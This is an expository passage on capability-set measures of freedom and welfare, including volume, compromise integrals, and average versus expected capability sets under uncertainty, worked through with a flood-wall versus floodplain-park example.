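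The theorem covers linear budget sets, which contain everything a person can afford with a fixed budget at fixed prices. With two goods, such a set is a triangle. Suppose one person can afford at most 8 units of the first good or 2 of the second, and another can afford at most 4 of either. Halving the scale for the first good changes these limits to (4, 2) and (2, 4), which are mirror images. The rescaled sets therefore rank equally by symmetry, and the original sets rank equally by invariance. Both original triangles have an area of 8, and the same argument works for any two triangles of equal area. Monotonicity then ranks triangles of different areas.

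Symmetry is the weak point because, as Fayard and colleagues point out, someone who cares more about one dimension than another would not be indifferent between two sets that are mirror images. *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets* also disputes Xu's axioms and proposes ranking budget sets by how far they extend along a ray from the origin. Along the ray where both goods are equal, the first triangle reaches (1.6, 1.6) and the second reaches (2, 2), so the two are no longer tied. But someone has to choose the ray, much as Gaertner and Xu's rule requires someone to choose a reference point.

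Another problem with applying the volume measure to capability sets is that adding the same number to every score can change the ranking, even though nothing about the people has changed. For example, {(4, 1)} and {(2, 2)} both have a dominated region with an area of 4. If the analyst adds 1 to every score, they become {(5, 2)} and {(3, 3)}, with areas of 10 and 9, so the first set ranks higher. If the analyst subtracts 1 instead, they become {(3, 0)} and {(1, 1)}, with areas of 0 and 1, so the second ranks higher.

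Under the scaling axiom, multiplying a dimension's scale by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant can. Volume is therefore meaningful only if zero on each dimension means a complete absence of what it measures. This is true of the number of destinations within reach, but usually not of a health score from 0 to 10, because the council could equally have used a scale from 1 to 11.

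A capability set can also gain an option without gaining any volume. Adding (2, 0) to {(1, 1)} lets the person double her health score, but because the new option's income score is zero, it extends the dominated region only by a line, which has no area. If both scales started one point higher, the sets would be {(2, 2)} and {(2, 2), (3, 1)}, and the extra option would raise the area from 4 to 5.

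### The compromise measure

Fayard and colleagues keep the idea of measuring the dominated region, but give more weight to the parts that the person values more. The person's value function *v* scores each being-vector, and a second function φ expresses the person's attitude to freedom. The score of a set *A* is the integral

Φ(*A*) = ∫ φ(*v*(*a*)) d*a*

over all being-vectors *a* in the dominated region of *A*. The analyst in effect divides the region into tiny squares, multiplies the area of each by φ(*v*(*a*)), and adds up the results. If φ is constant, this gives the volume measure, apart from a constant factor.

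In this example, *v* = *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are the two scores, and φ leaves *v* unchanged. The dominated region of *A* is a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high. Its area is 30 and the average of *x* + *y* over it is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so *A* scores 6.5 × 30 = 195. The region for *C* splits into a strip 2 wide and 10 high and one 3 wide and 5 high. The average value is 6 in both, so *C* scores 6 × 20 + 6 × 15 = 210. The region for *B* splits into eight strips, and *B* scores 204.

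Squaring *v* gives even more weight to the most valuable being-vectors, and taking its square root gives relatively more weight to the less valuable ones:

| Rule | *A* | *B* | *C* | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best option only | 13 | 9 | 12 | *A* |
| φ = *v*² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | *A* |
| φ = *v* | 195 | 204 | 210 | *C* |
| φ = √*v* | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | *B* |
| Area (φ = 1) | 30 | 36 | 35 | *B* |
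| Lowest value not fully covered | 3 | 8 | 5 | *B* |

The first row is what Fayard and colleagues call the instrumental extreme, where only the best option matters. The last row is their intrinsic extreme, where a person counts as free to reach a given value only if, for every being-vector with that value, she can reach it or something at least as good on every dimension. *A* scores only 3 here because it never allows an income above 3, however much health the person gives up. Fayard and colleagues give *B* a 7 in their text, but *B*'s dominated region covers every being-vector whose scores add up to less than 8.

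The winner changes with φ, but the council may not need to know φ exactly. If φ is a power of *v*, *C* wins for any power between 0.6 and 1.6, so people who agree that their attitude lies in that range don't have to settle on one number.

Fayard and colleagues prove that the measure satisfies five axioms:

1. **Insignificant options.** Adding options that the set already dominates does not change its score.
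2. **Strong monotonicity.** A dominating set scores at least as high, and scores strictly higher if it adds a region with some volume.
3. **Continuity.** For any score between those of two sets, some set has that score. It includes everything that both sets dominate and nothing that neither dominates.
4. **Scaling.** Multiplying the scores on a dimension by a positive number does not change the ranking, provided the analyst adjusts *v* to match.
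5. **Bounds.** The score lies between those of two benchmark sets. The upper one contains every being-vector as valuable as the set's best option, and the lower one contains every being-vector at the value that defines the intrinsic extreme.

With φ = *v*, for example, *B* scores 204, between its benchmarks' scores of 170.7 and 243. The second axiom is the main improvement on the reference-point rule, because removing (2, 10) from *C* now always lowers its score. The wording refers to volume because adding (2, 0) to {(1, 1)} still does not raise the measure.

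The proofs show that the measure meets the axioms, but not that it is the only measure that does. Anyone who accepts Pattanaik and Xu's axioms must compare sets by counting their options. The five axioms here allow any continuous, positive φ, so *A*, *B* or *C* can rank first depending on which φ is used, and the axioms give no reason to choose one φ over another.

Moving the zero can change the result here too. If the analyst adds 2 to every score and keeps φ = *v* = *x* + *y*, *A* scores 510, *B* 580 and *C* 573. *B* now ranks above *C*, although adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how anyone ranks the being-vectors.

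A person's attitude to freedom is also difficult to measure separately from her values, because the formula uses φ and *v* only in combination. Someone with *v* = *x* + *y* whose φ squares it gets the same scores as someone with *v* = (*x* + *y*)² whose φ leaves it unchanged. The analyst would have to establish *v* first, for example by asking about improvements in outcomes that are certain, and then ask about sets to find φ. Fayard and colleagues leave the method for eliciting φ to future work.

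They also concede that people may be unable to compare all being-vectors, which a value function requires them to do. A council that knew a household's *v* could predict which option the household would pick, but councils usually lack this knowledge, which was one reason for using capability sets. In their 2022 paper on policy design, Fayard and colleagues doubted that a single figure for welfare would be useful. The new measure produces one for each person, so it seems better suited to helping someone assess her own options than to replacing the frontier in a council's report.

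Fayard and colleagues give a general method for calculating the score of a finite frontier. It adds the integrals for the individual options, subtracts those for the overlaps between pairs, adds back those for the overlaps between triples, and so on. A frontier with *n* options requires 2ⁿ − 1 integrals, which is 255 for the eight options in *B* and more than a million for 20 options. With two dimensions, the analyst can instead use strips, which require only *n* integrals.

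With more dimensions, the analyst can avoid the exponential growth in *n* by cutting the space into boxes at the scores of the frontier's options. Each box lies entirely inside or entirely outside the dominated region. Twenty options give at most 8,000 boxes in three dimensions and 3.2 million in five. An analyst who needs only an approximate score can draw random being-vectors and average φ(*v*), counting vectors outside the dominated region as zero.

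### Can a single option offer freedom?

*A* scores 195 even though it contains only one option and so offers no choice at all. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* helps to explain why a measure might have to allow this. It argues for five conditions on the value of choice as such:

1. A set offers some valuable freedom if reasonable people could disagree about which of its options is best.
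2. Adding an option that every reasonable person would rank below the existing ones does not increase freedom.
3. Adding an option never reduces freedom.
4. A single option offers no freedom of choice.
5. If one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third.

These conditions contradict one another. People could disagree about whether (8, 2) or (2, 8) is better, so the two together offer some freedom. Adding (9, 9) can't reduce that freedom, so all three options together also offer some. But (9, 9) alone offers no freedom, and adding the other two to it adds none, because everyone would rank them below it. By this reasoning, the same three options offer no freedom.

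Any ranking of sets must violate one of the conditions. Counting violates the second because it rewards inferior options. The compromise measure violates the fourth because it gives {(9, 9)} the same score as all three options and a higher score than (8, 2) and (2, 8) together. This is reasonable if the council wants to know how much a household can achieve, but misleading if it wants to know whether the household has any say, because a compulsory scheme that gave everyone (9, 9) would score higher than a choice between (8, 2) and (2, 8).

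### The wall and the park in a dry year

If households value the sum of their two scores, most of the rules rank the park above the wall in a dry year. The park's best option is worth 14, compared with 12 for the wall, and its dominated region has an area of 52, compared with 43. The compromise measure with φ = *v* is 378 for the park and 274 for the wall. Counting options gives a tie, since each set has two. Only the intrinsic extreme ranks the wall higher, by 7 to 6, because the park plan never allows an income above 6. The council could reasonably treat the park as better in dry years unless it was especially worried about households that need a high income.

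In a flood year, the wall's set dominates the park's, so any rule that respects dominance ranks the wall at least as high as the park. The council has to choose before it knows which kind of year is coming. For each policy, it could score the sets for the two kinds of year and average the scores, or average the two sets and score the result. The second method requires a way to average sets.

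## How can capability sets from different states be averaged?

The council knows from its flood forecast how likely each kind of year is, but not how much income a household would give up for a point of health. In *A framework for expected capability sets*, Fayard and colleagues likewise assume that the policy maker has probabilities for the states but no weights for the dimensions of welfare. They propose two ways to merge an act's capability sets from the different states into one.

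Merging the sets lets the council leave the trade-off between health and income to the household. If the council scored each state's set and averaged the scores, it would first have to choose a measure, such as volume, and defend it. But when merging the sets, the analyst multiplies the scores on each dimension by probabilities, so those scores should be utilities, although Fayard and colleagues describe them as value functions.

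### The average capability set

The average capability set contains every average that the analyst can form by taking one being-vector from each state's set. For an act that leads to the sets *A₁* to *Aₙ* in states *s₁* to *sₙ*, its members are all the vectors

*p*(*s₁*) · *b₁* + … + *p*(*sₙ*) · *bₙ*

with *b₁* in *A₁*, *b₂* in *A₂* and so on. Fayard and colleagues use an example with two equally likely states. The household can choose between (2, 7) and (3, 4) in state 1, and between (4, 3) and (7, 2) in state 2. If the scores are again for health and income, there are four averages:

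| Choice in state 1 | Average with (4, 3) in state 2 | Average with (7, 2) in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 7) | (3, 5) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (5, 3) |

Since (4.5, 4.5) dominates (3.5, 3.5), the frontier of the average set is (3, 5), (4.5, 4.5) and (5, 3).

Each average comes from a plan for what the household would choose in each state. Ten options in each of five states already give 100,000 plans. An analyst who needs only the frontier can avoid listing them all by solving a programme that maximises the average score on every dimension.

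Fayard and colleagues object that the average set can contain being-vectors that the household cannot attain in any state. In state 1 its health is never above 3, and in state 2 its income is never above 3, so it can never have 4.5 of both. The other three averages are also unattainable, because neither state has an option at least as high on both dimensions.

An average of being-vectors can be out of reach in every state, because it can combine good health from one state with a good income from another. This can't happen with a single dimension, because an average of numbers never exceeds the highest of them.

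The point (4.5, 4.5) is still correct as an average. If the states were two kinds of year, a household that chose (2, 7) in every year of the first kind and (7, 2) in every year of the second would average 4.5 on each dimension in the long run. The figure is misleading only if it is taken to describe what the household can have in a single year.

The average set can also contain extra being-vectors when every state offers the same options. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Fayard and colleagues imagine a shopper who goes at random to one of two identical market stalls and can afford one basket. Each stall sells a basket with 2 apples and 4 carrots and another with 4 apples and 2 carrots. The average set contains (2, 4), (4, 2) and also (3, 3), which is the average result of planning to buy a different basket at each stall. But on a single trip, the shopper can't come home with 3 apples and 3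 carrots.

### Two limits on the merged set

Fayard and colleagues base their alternative on two principles about choice. The first is that a household likes the union of two sets at least as much as either set alone. The second is that it likes either set at least as much as the overlap between the regions the two sets dominate, since having fewer options is never an improvement.

These principles suggest a lower and an upper limit when applied to the states. The lower limit is the guaranteed set, which contains the being-vectors that lie in the dominated region of every state. To find its frontier, the analyst takes one option from each state and keeps the lower score on each dimension. In the two-state example, the four pairs of options give (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 2). The vector (3, 3) dominates the rest, so the household can have at least 3 of both health and income whichever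 state occurs.

The upper limit is the union of the states' dominated regions. It contains everything that the household could match or exceed in at least one state, and here its frontier consists of all four original options. Fayard and colleagues require the merged set to respect both limits:

guaranteed set ⊆ dominated region of the merged set ⊆ union of the states' dominated regions

The average set covers the guaranteed set, since (3.5, 3.5) dominates (3, 3), but all four of its members lie outside the union.

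Many other sets respect the limits, including the guaranteed set and the union, neither of which depends on how likely each state is. Fayard and colleagues therefore treat the limits as a requirement and define the merged set separately.

The upper limit doesn't follow from the principles alone, because they imply that the union is at least as good as each state's set, but not that it is at least as good as an average of those sets. The union is at least as good as the average set for a household that ranks options by a weighted sum of their scores. Its best result in the average set is the average of its best results in the two states, which can't exceed the higher of the two, and that higher result is available in the union. With equal weights, for example, the best total is 9 in both the union and the average set.

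If a household cares only about the lower of its two scores, its best result is 3 in the union but 4.5 in the average set. The upper limit therefore matters most for households that want balance between the scores. Whether it is justified depends on whether they need that balance within each state or only on average.

### The expected capability set

Fayard and colleagues define the expected capability set as the Pareto frontier of the averages *p*(*s₁*) · *b₁* + … + *p*(*sₙ*) · *bₙ* that satisfy two constraints:

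- Each *b* lies in the dominated region of its state's capability set. The analyst may therefore use one of the household's options or lower some of its scores.
- For any two states, the *b* from one weakly dominates the *b* from the other.

Lowering the scores is often the only way to satisfy the ordering constraint. In the two-state example, neither option in state 1 dominates or is dominated by either option in state 2, so the analyst could not average any of them without changing their scores.

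To combine (2, 7) with (4, 3), the analyst has two possibilities. One is to keep (2, 7) and lower (4, 3) to (2, 3), which averages (2, 5). The other is to keep (4, 3) and lower (2, 7) to (2, 3), which averages (3, 3). In both cases, the lowered vector takes the lower score of the pair on each dimension. Lowering it further would only reduce the average. The same steps for the other pairs give eight candidates:

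| Option in state 1 | Option in state 2 | Lower score on each dimension | Average if state 1's option is kept | Average if state 2's option is kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 7) | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | **(2, 5)** | (3, 3) |
| (2, 7) | (7, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 4.5) | (4.5, 2) |
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3, 3) | **(3, 3.5)** | **(3.5, 3)** |
| (3, 4) | (7, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | **(5, 2)** |

The four points in bold dominate the rest, so the expected capability set is (2, 5), (3, 3.5), (3.5, 3) and (5, 2). Each is no better in either dimension than one of the original options. For example, the household can match (2, 5) in state 1 by choosing (2, 7).

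The plan behind (4.5, 4.5) contributes much less here. It combines (2, 7) with (7, 2), between which health and income move in opposite directions, so the analyst has to lower one of them to (2, 2). The result is (2, 4.5) or (4.5, 2), and neither reaches the frontier. The ordering constraint allows only combinations in which health and income rise and fall together from state to state, so averaging a state of good health and low income with its opposite can't offset the low income.

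The expected capability set still depends on the probabilities of the states. If state 1 has a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the set becomes (2, 6.2), (3, 3.8), (3.2, 3) and (3.8, 2). Its high-income end moves towards state 1's (2, 7), and the household loses some of the health that only state 2 offers.

For the shopper at the market, the expected capability set contains only (2, 4) and (4, 2). Whenever all states offer the same set, the expected set is that set, because it must lie between the guaranteed set and the union, which are then identical.

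### The integer programme

The table method works for any number of states, but the analyst has to try every possible ranking of the states' vectors. The highest-ranked vector keeps its scores, and each lower-ranked one takes the lowest score so far on each dimension. With ten states and 50 options in each, there are more than 10²³ combinations of options and rankings. Fayard and colleagues therefore set up the problem as an integer programme, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

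One type of switch, δ, links each state's vector *b* to the household's options, with a separate δ for each option. If an option's δ is 0, *b* can't exceed that option on any dimension. If it is 1, the programme adds a large number *M* to the limit, so the option no longer restricts *b*. Another constraint requires at least one δ in each state to be 0, which keeps *b* within the dominated region.

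The other type of switch, *d*, orders the states. For states 1 and 2, setting *d₁₂* to 0 prevents state 1's vector from exceeding state 2's on any dimension, and setting *d₂₁* to 0 does the reverse. Setting either switch to 1 removes its restriction, again by adding *M*. The two switches can't both be 1, so one of the vectors must weakly dominate the other.

To obtain (2, 5), for instance, the solution uses *b₁* = (2, 7) and *b₂* = (2, 3). The switches for (2, 7) in state 1 and (4, 3) in state 2 are 0, and those for the other two options are 1. State 1's vector is higher, so *d₁₂* is 1 and *d₂₁* is 0. Fayard and colleagues print the correct vectors but reverse state 2's δ switches, which would limit that state's income to 2.

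*M* has to be large enough to remove a restriction completely. In this example it is 10. With an *M* of 2, the limit from (3, 4) would still keep state 1's income at or below 6, and the programme would leave out (2, 5).

The programme needs one δ for each option in each state and two *d* switches for each pair of states:

| States | Options per state | δ switches | *d* switches | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
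| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 380 | 1,380 |

The number of *d* switches grows with the square of the number of states. Extra welfare dimensions add constraints but no switches, and the amount of computation tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for a single capability set. The analyst must also solve the programme many times to trace the frontier. Fayard and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest approximate search methods as a last resort.

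If a capability set has infinitely many members, the analyst can't give each one a switch. Fayard and colleagues have a second version for this case, in which they assume that each set is a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. They replace the δ switches with the constraints that define the household's options, such as its limits on money and time. The analyst can therefore include one copy of the previous section's programme for each state, without first calculating each state's frontier.

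A larger example shows why the output is worth checking. State 1 has a probability of 0.8 and offers (3, 10), (4, 5), (7, 3) and (8, 1), while state 2 offers (2, 5), (5, 4) and (10, 2). Fayard and colleagues list nine being-vectors in the expected capability set, but the table method gives 24 candidates, ten of them on the frontier. The vector missing from their list is (3.6, 5), which combines (4, 5) with (2, 5) without lowering either.

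### Six properties and their proofs

Fayard and colleagues prove six propositions about the expected capability set, inspired by Savage's axioms. Most of the proofs take only a few lines:

1. With one dimension and a single outcome in each state, the expected capability set equals the expected utility. Any two numbers are already in order, so the ordering constraint has no effect, and the highest average leaves every outcome as it is.
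2. The expected capability set stays within the union of the dominated regions. The vectors in each combination are in order, so one of them is at least as high as all the others on every dimension. It is then at least as high as the average, and the household can match it in the state it belongs to.
3. The expected capability set covers the guaranteed set. If a being-vector lies in every state's dominated region, the analyst can use it in every state, and the average is the vector itself.
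4. Adding a constant to all scores on a dimension, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes the expected capability set in the same way. Neither operation affects which vectors dominate which.
5. If every state's set gets better or stays the same, so does the expected capability set. Any combination that was available before the change is still available after it.
6. If one state's set weakly dominates another's, moving probability to the better state can't make the expected capability set worse.

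The fourth property is an advantage over volume, because moving the zero of a scale never changes a dominance comparison between expected capability sets. Fayard and colleagues also allow a multiplier of zero, but the result fails in that case. In the two-state example, multiplying health by zero turns the four being-vectors into (0, 5), (0, 3.5), (0, 3) and (0, 2), and only (0, 5) belongs on a frontier.

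The proof of the sixth property has a gap. Suppose the probability of the worse state falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the probability of the better state rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If a combination uses the higher vector in the better state, the average rises, as it should. But a combination may use the higher vector in the worse state. In that case, Fayard and colleagues swap the two vectors, which reduces the weight on the higher one from 0.8 to 0.3 and can lower the average.

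The missing step in the proof is simple. Anything achievable in the worse state is also achievable in the better one, so the analyst can use the higher vector in both states. The new average is then at least as high as the old one, and the proposition holds.

### Where the average set fails

The average set has four of the six properties. It can include points outside the union of the dominated regions, such as (4.5, 4.5), and it can get worse in some respects when a better state becomes more likely.

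Fayard and colleagues demonstrate the problem with probabilities in a small example. State 1 offers only (0, 1), while state 2 offers (0, 1) and (1, 0), so state 2 is at least as good for everyone. The average set contains (0, 1) and one other being-vector, which depends on the probability of state 2:

| Probability of state 2 | Average set | Expected capability set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1), (0.5, 0) |
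| 0.75 | (0, 1), (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1), (0.75, 0) |

When state 2 becomes more likely, the average set no longer contains (0.5, 0.5) or any point that matches it on both dimensions. A household that wants balance could therefore seem worse off even though its prospects have improved. The expected capability set, by contrast, only improves, because (0.75, 0) dominates (0.5, 0).

This failure disappears if the household can also choose mixtures of its options. Suppose state 2 offers every point on the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0). When state 2 has a probability of 0.75, the household can choose about (0.67, 0.33) in that state and still average (0.5, 0.5). The same reasoning works whenever the better state's dominated region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

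Fayard and colleagues assume that infinite sets are polytopes. Polytopes are convex, so under this assumption the average set has five of the six properties. The only remaining objection is that the average can exceed the upper limit, even when the sets are convex. If the household's only outcome is (8, 2) in one state and (2, 8) in the other, both sets are convex, but with equal odds their average is (5, 5), which lies outside the union.

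Fayard and colleagues also prove that the average set always covers the expected one, because replacing each lowered vector with the option it came from either raises the average or leaves it unchanged. In the two-state example, (3, 5) dominates (2, 5), and (5, 3) dominates (5, 2). Fayard and colleagues recommend the expected capability set for one person facing several possible states, and the average set for combining the results of different citizens.

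### Other ways to average sets

The proposition establishes agreement with expected utility only for one dimension. With the single outcomes (8, 2) and (2, 8) at equal odds, averaging each dimension separately gives (5, 5), but the expected capability set is (5, 2) and (2, 5). This set contains two being-vectors, although the household has no choice in either state. For single outcomes with several dimensions, the two methods agree only if the outcomes are already in order. The park's original outcomes, (8, 6) and (4, 3), are in order and average (7.2, 5.4) under either method.

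The expected capability set is also not the only rule with all six properties. Another rule uses expected utility when there is one dimension and the guaranteed set when there are more. It has all six properties, but it ignores how likely each state is when there are two or more dimensions. The propositions therefore show that the expected capability set has six sensible properties, but not that it is the right way to merge sets.

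*Random Pareto front surfaces* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2024) offers a more serious alternative. The analyst fixes a reference point below all the options, measures how far each state's dominated region extends from it in each direction, and averages those distances across states. In the two-state example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, state 1's region extends to (2, 4) and state 2's to (1.5, 3) in the direction where income is twice health, so the average region extends to (1.75, 3.5).

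This method also has all six properties if the analyst moves the reference point whenever the scales change. Its result always lies within the expected capability set. Points along the same upward line are always in order, so every average that Tu and colleagues would form also satisfies the constraints of Fayard and colleagues. Here the expected capability set reaches (2, 4) in the same direction, because (2, 5) covers it. The advantage of the expected capability set is that it requires no reference point.

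Another candidate is the Vorob'ev mean, which *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) uses to display results. Each being-vector has an attainment probability, which is the probability that it lies in the dominated region of the state that occurs. The Vorob'ev mean contains every being-vector whose attainment probability is above a threshold, and the analyst picks the threshold that makes the mean's size equal to the average size of the states' dominated regions.

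With only a few states, there may be no such threshold. In the two-state example, each state's region has an area of 18, but every threshold gives either the guaranteed set, with an area of 9, or the union, with an area of 27. The method also doesn't match expected utility. For the earlier act with equally likely utilities of 8, 3, 4 and 5.5, every threshold gives one of those four numbers, not the expected utility of 5.125. The method is better suited to problems with many states, where the attainment probability changes gradually.

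### The wall and the park

With a flood probability of 0.2, the council can now merge each act's dry-year and flood-year sets:

| Act | Frontier of the average set | Expected capability set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood wall | (5, 6.8), (5.2, 6.4), (6.6, 4.4), (6.8, 4) | (5, 6.8), (6.8, 4) |
| Floodplain park | (6.8, 5.8), (7.2, 5.4), (7.6, 4.2), (8, 3.8) | (6.8, 5.8), (7.2, 5.4), (7.6, 4), (8, 3.8) |

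The ordering constraint removes two of the wall's being-vectors. One of them, (5.2, 6.4), comes from choosing (5, 7) in a dry year and (6, 4) in a flood year. Neither option dominates the other, so the analyst has to lower (6, 4) to (5, 4). The average then falls to (5, 6.4), which (5, 6.8) dominates.

Neither act's merged set dominates the other's, whichever method the council uses. The park's (6.8, 5.8) dominates the wall's (6.8, 4), but the park can't match the wall's (5, 6.8), because the park's average income never exceeds 5.8. The case for the wall therefore depends on households that need an average income above 5.8, or on what happens in the flood years, which make up only a fifth of each average.

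## Does the expected capability set give good advice?

The council could not use the merged sets to rank the wall against the park. For other pairs of acts, one merged set dominates the other, and the council would recommend the act with the dominant set. To test this advice, we can take a household with known tastes, work out how well it does under each act when it chooses after learning the state, and compare the result with the recommendation.

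### A household that adds up its scores

Suppose a household values a being-vector at *v* = *x* + *y*, where *x* is health and *y* is income. In the two-state example, it can choose between (2, 7) and (3, 4) in state 1, and between (4, 3) and (7, 2) in state 2. It picks (2, 7) in state 1 and (7, 2) in state 2, so it gets a value of 9 in either state.

The average set contains (4.5, 4.5), which is also worth 9. The expected capability set consists of (2, 5), (3, 3.5), (3.5, 3) and (5, 2), none of which is worth more than 7. A council that relied on the expected set would conclude that the household can expect at most 7, although the household is certain to get 9.

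Fayard and colleagues object to (4.5, 4.5) because the household cannot have that combination in any state. But in every state it can have a combination worth 9. The objection is good if the council wants to forecast levels of health and income, but weak if it wants to know how well off the household will be.

The average set is exact for every household whose value function is linear, meaning a weighted sum *w*·*b* = *w₁x* + *w₂y* with weights that are not negative. Let *mₗ* be the household's best value in state *sₗ*. For any plan that picks *b₁* in state 1, *b₂* in state 2 and so on:

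*w*·(*p₁b₁* + … + *pₙbₙ*) = *p₁*(*w*·*b₁*) + … + *pₙ*(*w*·*bₙ*) ≤ *p₁m₁* + … + *pₙmₙ*

The last two expressions are equal when the plan picks a best option in each state. The average set covers every plan, including that one, so its best value is what the household gets on average. This holds even if the council doesn't know the weights. *Nonlinear expectations of random sets* (Molchanov and Mühlemann, 2019) gives the general version, which uses support functions. A set's support function gives the highest weighted sum available in the set for each choice of weights. The average of the states' support functions is the support function of the average set.

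The result also covers households that are cautious about health or income if the scores are utilities, because utilities already reflect that caution. A linear *v* then rules out only attitudes to how health and income combine, such as multivariate risk aversion.

For a household that dislikes risk in the combined result, *v* is concave. The value of an average is then at least as high as the average of the values, which is Jensen's inequality:

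*v*(*p₁b₁* + … + *pₙbₙ*) ≥ *p₁v*(*b₁*) + … + *pₙv*(*bₙ*)

If each *b* is the household's choice in that state, the right-hand side is what it really gets. The left-hand side is the value of a point in the average set, so the best value in the average set is at least as high as the truth and often higher. The two-state example gives these results for five kinds of household:

| Value function | What the household gets on average | Best value in the average set | Best value in the expected set |
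| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* + *y* | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| *x* only | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| √(*xy*) | 3.74 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| The lower of *x* and *y* | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| The higher of *x* and *y* | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The expected set is accurate for the household that cares only about health and the one that needs health and income in equal amounts. It is too low for the other three. The average set is too high for the two households that want balance. Both sets are too low for the last household, which cares only about whichever score is higher and so gains from swings between the two.

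### A better set and a worse result

An error in a forecast matters less if it is about the same for every act. But the ordering constraint penalises some acts much more than others, and this can reverse a ranking.

Let act *f* again give (1, 0) or (0, 1) at equal odds, and let act *h* offer a choice between (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) in both states. Neither of *f*'s outcomes dominates the other, so the analyst has to lower one of them to (0, 0), and the expected set is (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The expected set for *h* is the same as its options in each state, and it dominates *f*'s. Yet the household that adds up its scores gets 1 under *f* and 0.6 under *h*, so if the council follows the expected sets, it makes this household 40% worse off in every state.

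The possible loss grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose there are five dimensions and five equally likely states, and *f* gives a score of 1 on a different dimension in each state. Its expected set then offers 0.2 on any one dimension. An act that always lets the household choose one dimension and score 0.21 on it has a better expected set, but the household gets 0.21 from that act instead of the 1 it would get from *f*.

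A defender of the expected set can reply that other households would be right to choose *h*. A household that cares only about health gets 0.5 on average under *f*, with an even chance of nothing, but 0.6 for certain under *h*. Also, *f* offers no choice, since the state of the world alone determines whether the household gets health or income.

The reply is correct, but it applies to fairly few linear households. If *w* is the weight on health and 1 − *w* the weight on income, *f* is worth 0.5 on average and *h* is worth 0.6*w* or 0.6(1 − *w*), whichever is higher. Act *h* is better only if one dimension has more than five-sixths of the weight. Some risk-averse households also prefer *h* when the weights are less unequal. With a weight of 0.8 on health, *f* gives 0.8 or 0.2 and *h* gives 0.48 for certain, so a risk-neutral household prefers *f*. If the household's utility is the square root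 of these values, *f* has an expected utility of 0.67 and *h* has 0.69, so the household prefers *h*.

Reasonable households disagree about *f* and *h*, so the council should not rank them without knowing more about tastes. The average sets lead to the same conclusion, because neither dominates the other. The average set of *f* is (0.5, 0.5), and the frontier for *h* is (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6).

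Average sets can also mislead a council. The average set of *f*, (0.5, 0.5), dominates that of an act that gives (0.4, 0.4) in both states, but a household that values only the lower of its two scores gets 0 under *f* and 0.4 under the other act. The expected sets don't rank these two acts, which is safer.

The council could therefore require both comparisons to agree before it recommends an act. This would prevent both mistakes, but it would not guarantee good advice. Suppose one act gives (5, 1) or (5, 9) at equal odds and another gives (4, 4) for certain. The first act's second outcome is at least as high as its first on both scores, so both merged sets are (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). But a household that values only its lower score gets an average of 3 from the first act, which gives it 1 or 5, and gets 4 from the second.

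### Help in good years or bad years

The ordering constraint also favours acts whose good results occur together. The all-or-nothing act *g*, which gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability, has the expected set (0.5, 0.5), because its outcomes are already in order. This dominates the expected set of *f*. Additive utility ranks the two acts equally, and anyone with multivariate risk aversion prefers *f*. Comparing expected sets therefore favours *g*, contrary to such people's preferences, on a question that the council may have meant to leave open.

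This could affect real decisions. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and a household scores (5, 6) in good years and (5, 4) in bad ones. A mobile clinic can add 2 points of health in one kind of year but not both:

| Clinic runs in | Good year | Bad year | Average | Expected capability set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good years | (7, 6) | (5, 4) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Bad years | (5, 6) | (7, 4) | (6, 5) | (5, 5), (6, 4) |

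If the council compares expected capability sets, it should send the clinic when incomes are already high. A household that adds up its scores gets the same average total under either plan. If it dislikes risk, it prefers to have the clinic when incomes are low, which gives it a total of 11 every year instead of 13 in good years and 9 in bad ones. There can be a case for sending the clinic in good years, as there was for paying households when their health is good. But the council would have to make that case, rather than settle the question unknowingly by using the averaging formula.

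Engineers have noticed the same difference between designs with equal averages. *Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts* (2025) describes two designs with the same probabilities for each objective taken alone. Results are more likely to be undominated when the objectives move in opposite directions, because a gain on one usually comes with a loss on the other. The ordering constraint excludes exactly these combinations of gain and loss.

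### The path behind each point

The expected set has a simpler interpretation in terms of attainment probabilities. In one dimension, expected utility is the sum of steps up from zero, each multiplied by the probability of reaching the top of that step. The earlier act with equally likely utilities of 8, 3, 4 and 5.5 is certain to reach 3, and has a 75% chance of reaching 4, a 50% chance of reaching 5.5 and a 25% chance of reaching 8. Its expected utility is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.75 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.25 = 5.125.

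With several dimensions, there are many ways up from zero. Draw any path that starts at zero and never falls on any dimension. In each state, follow the path until it leaves that state's dominated region, and call the last point inside *bₗ*. The path cannot return to the region later, because everything beyond that point is at least as high on every dimension. The points *b₁* to *bₙ* all lie on one rising path, so each pair is in order, as the constraint requires. Their average is

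*p₁b₁* + … + *pₙbₙ* = ∫ *a*(*z*) d*z*

where the integral runs along the path and *a*(*z*) is the attainment probability of the being-vector *z*. The two sides are equal because a small step d*z* forms part of *bₗ* in exactly those states where the household can reach it. The step therefore enters the average with the combined probability of those states, which is *a*(*z*).

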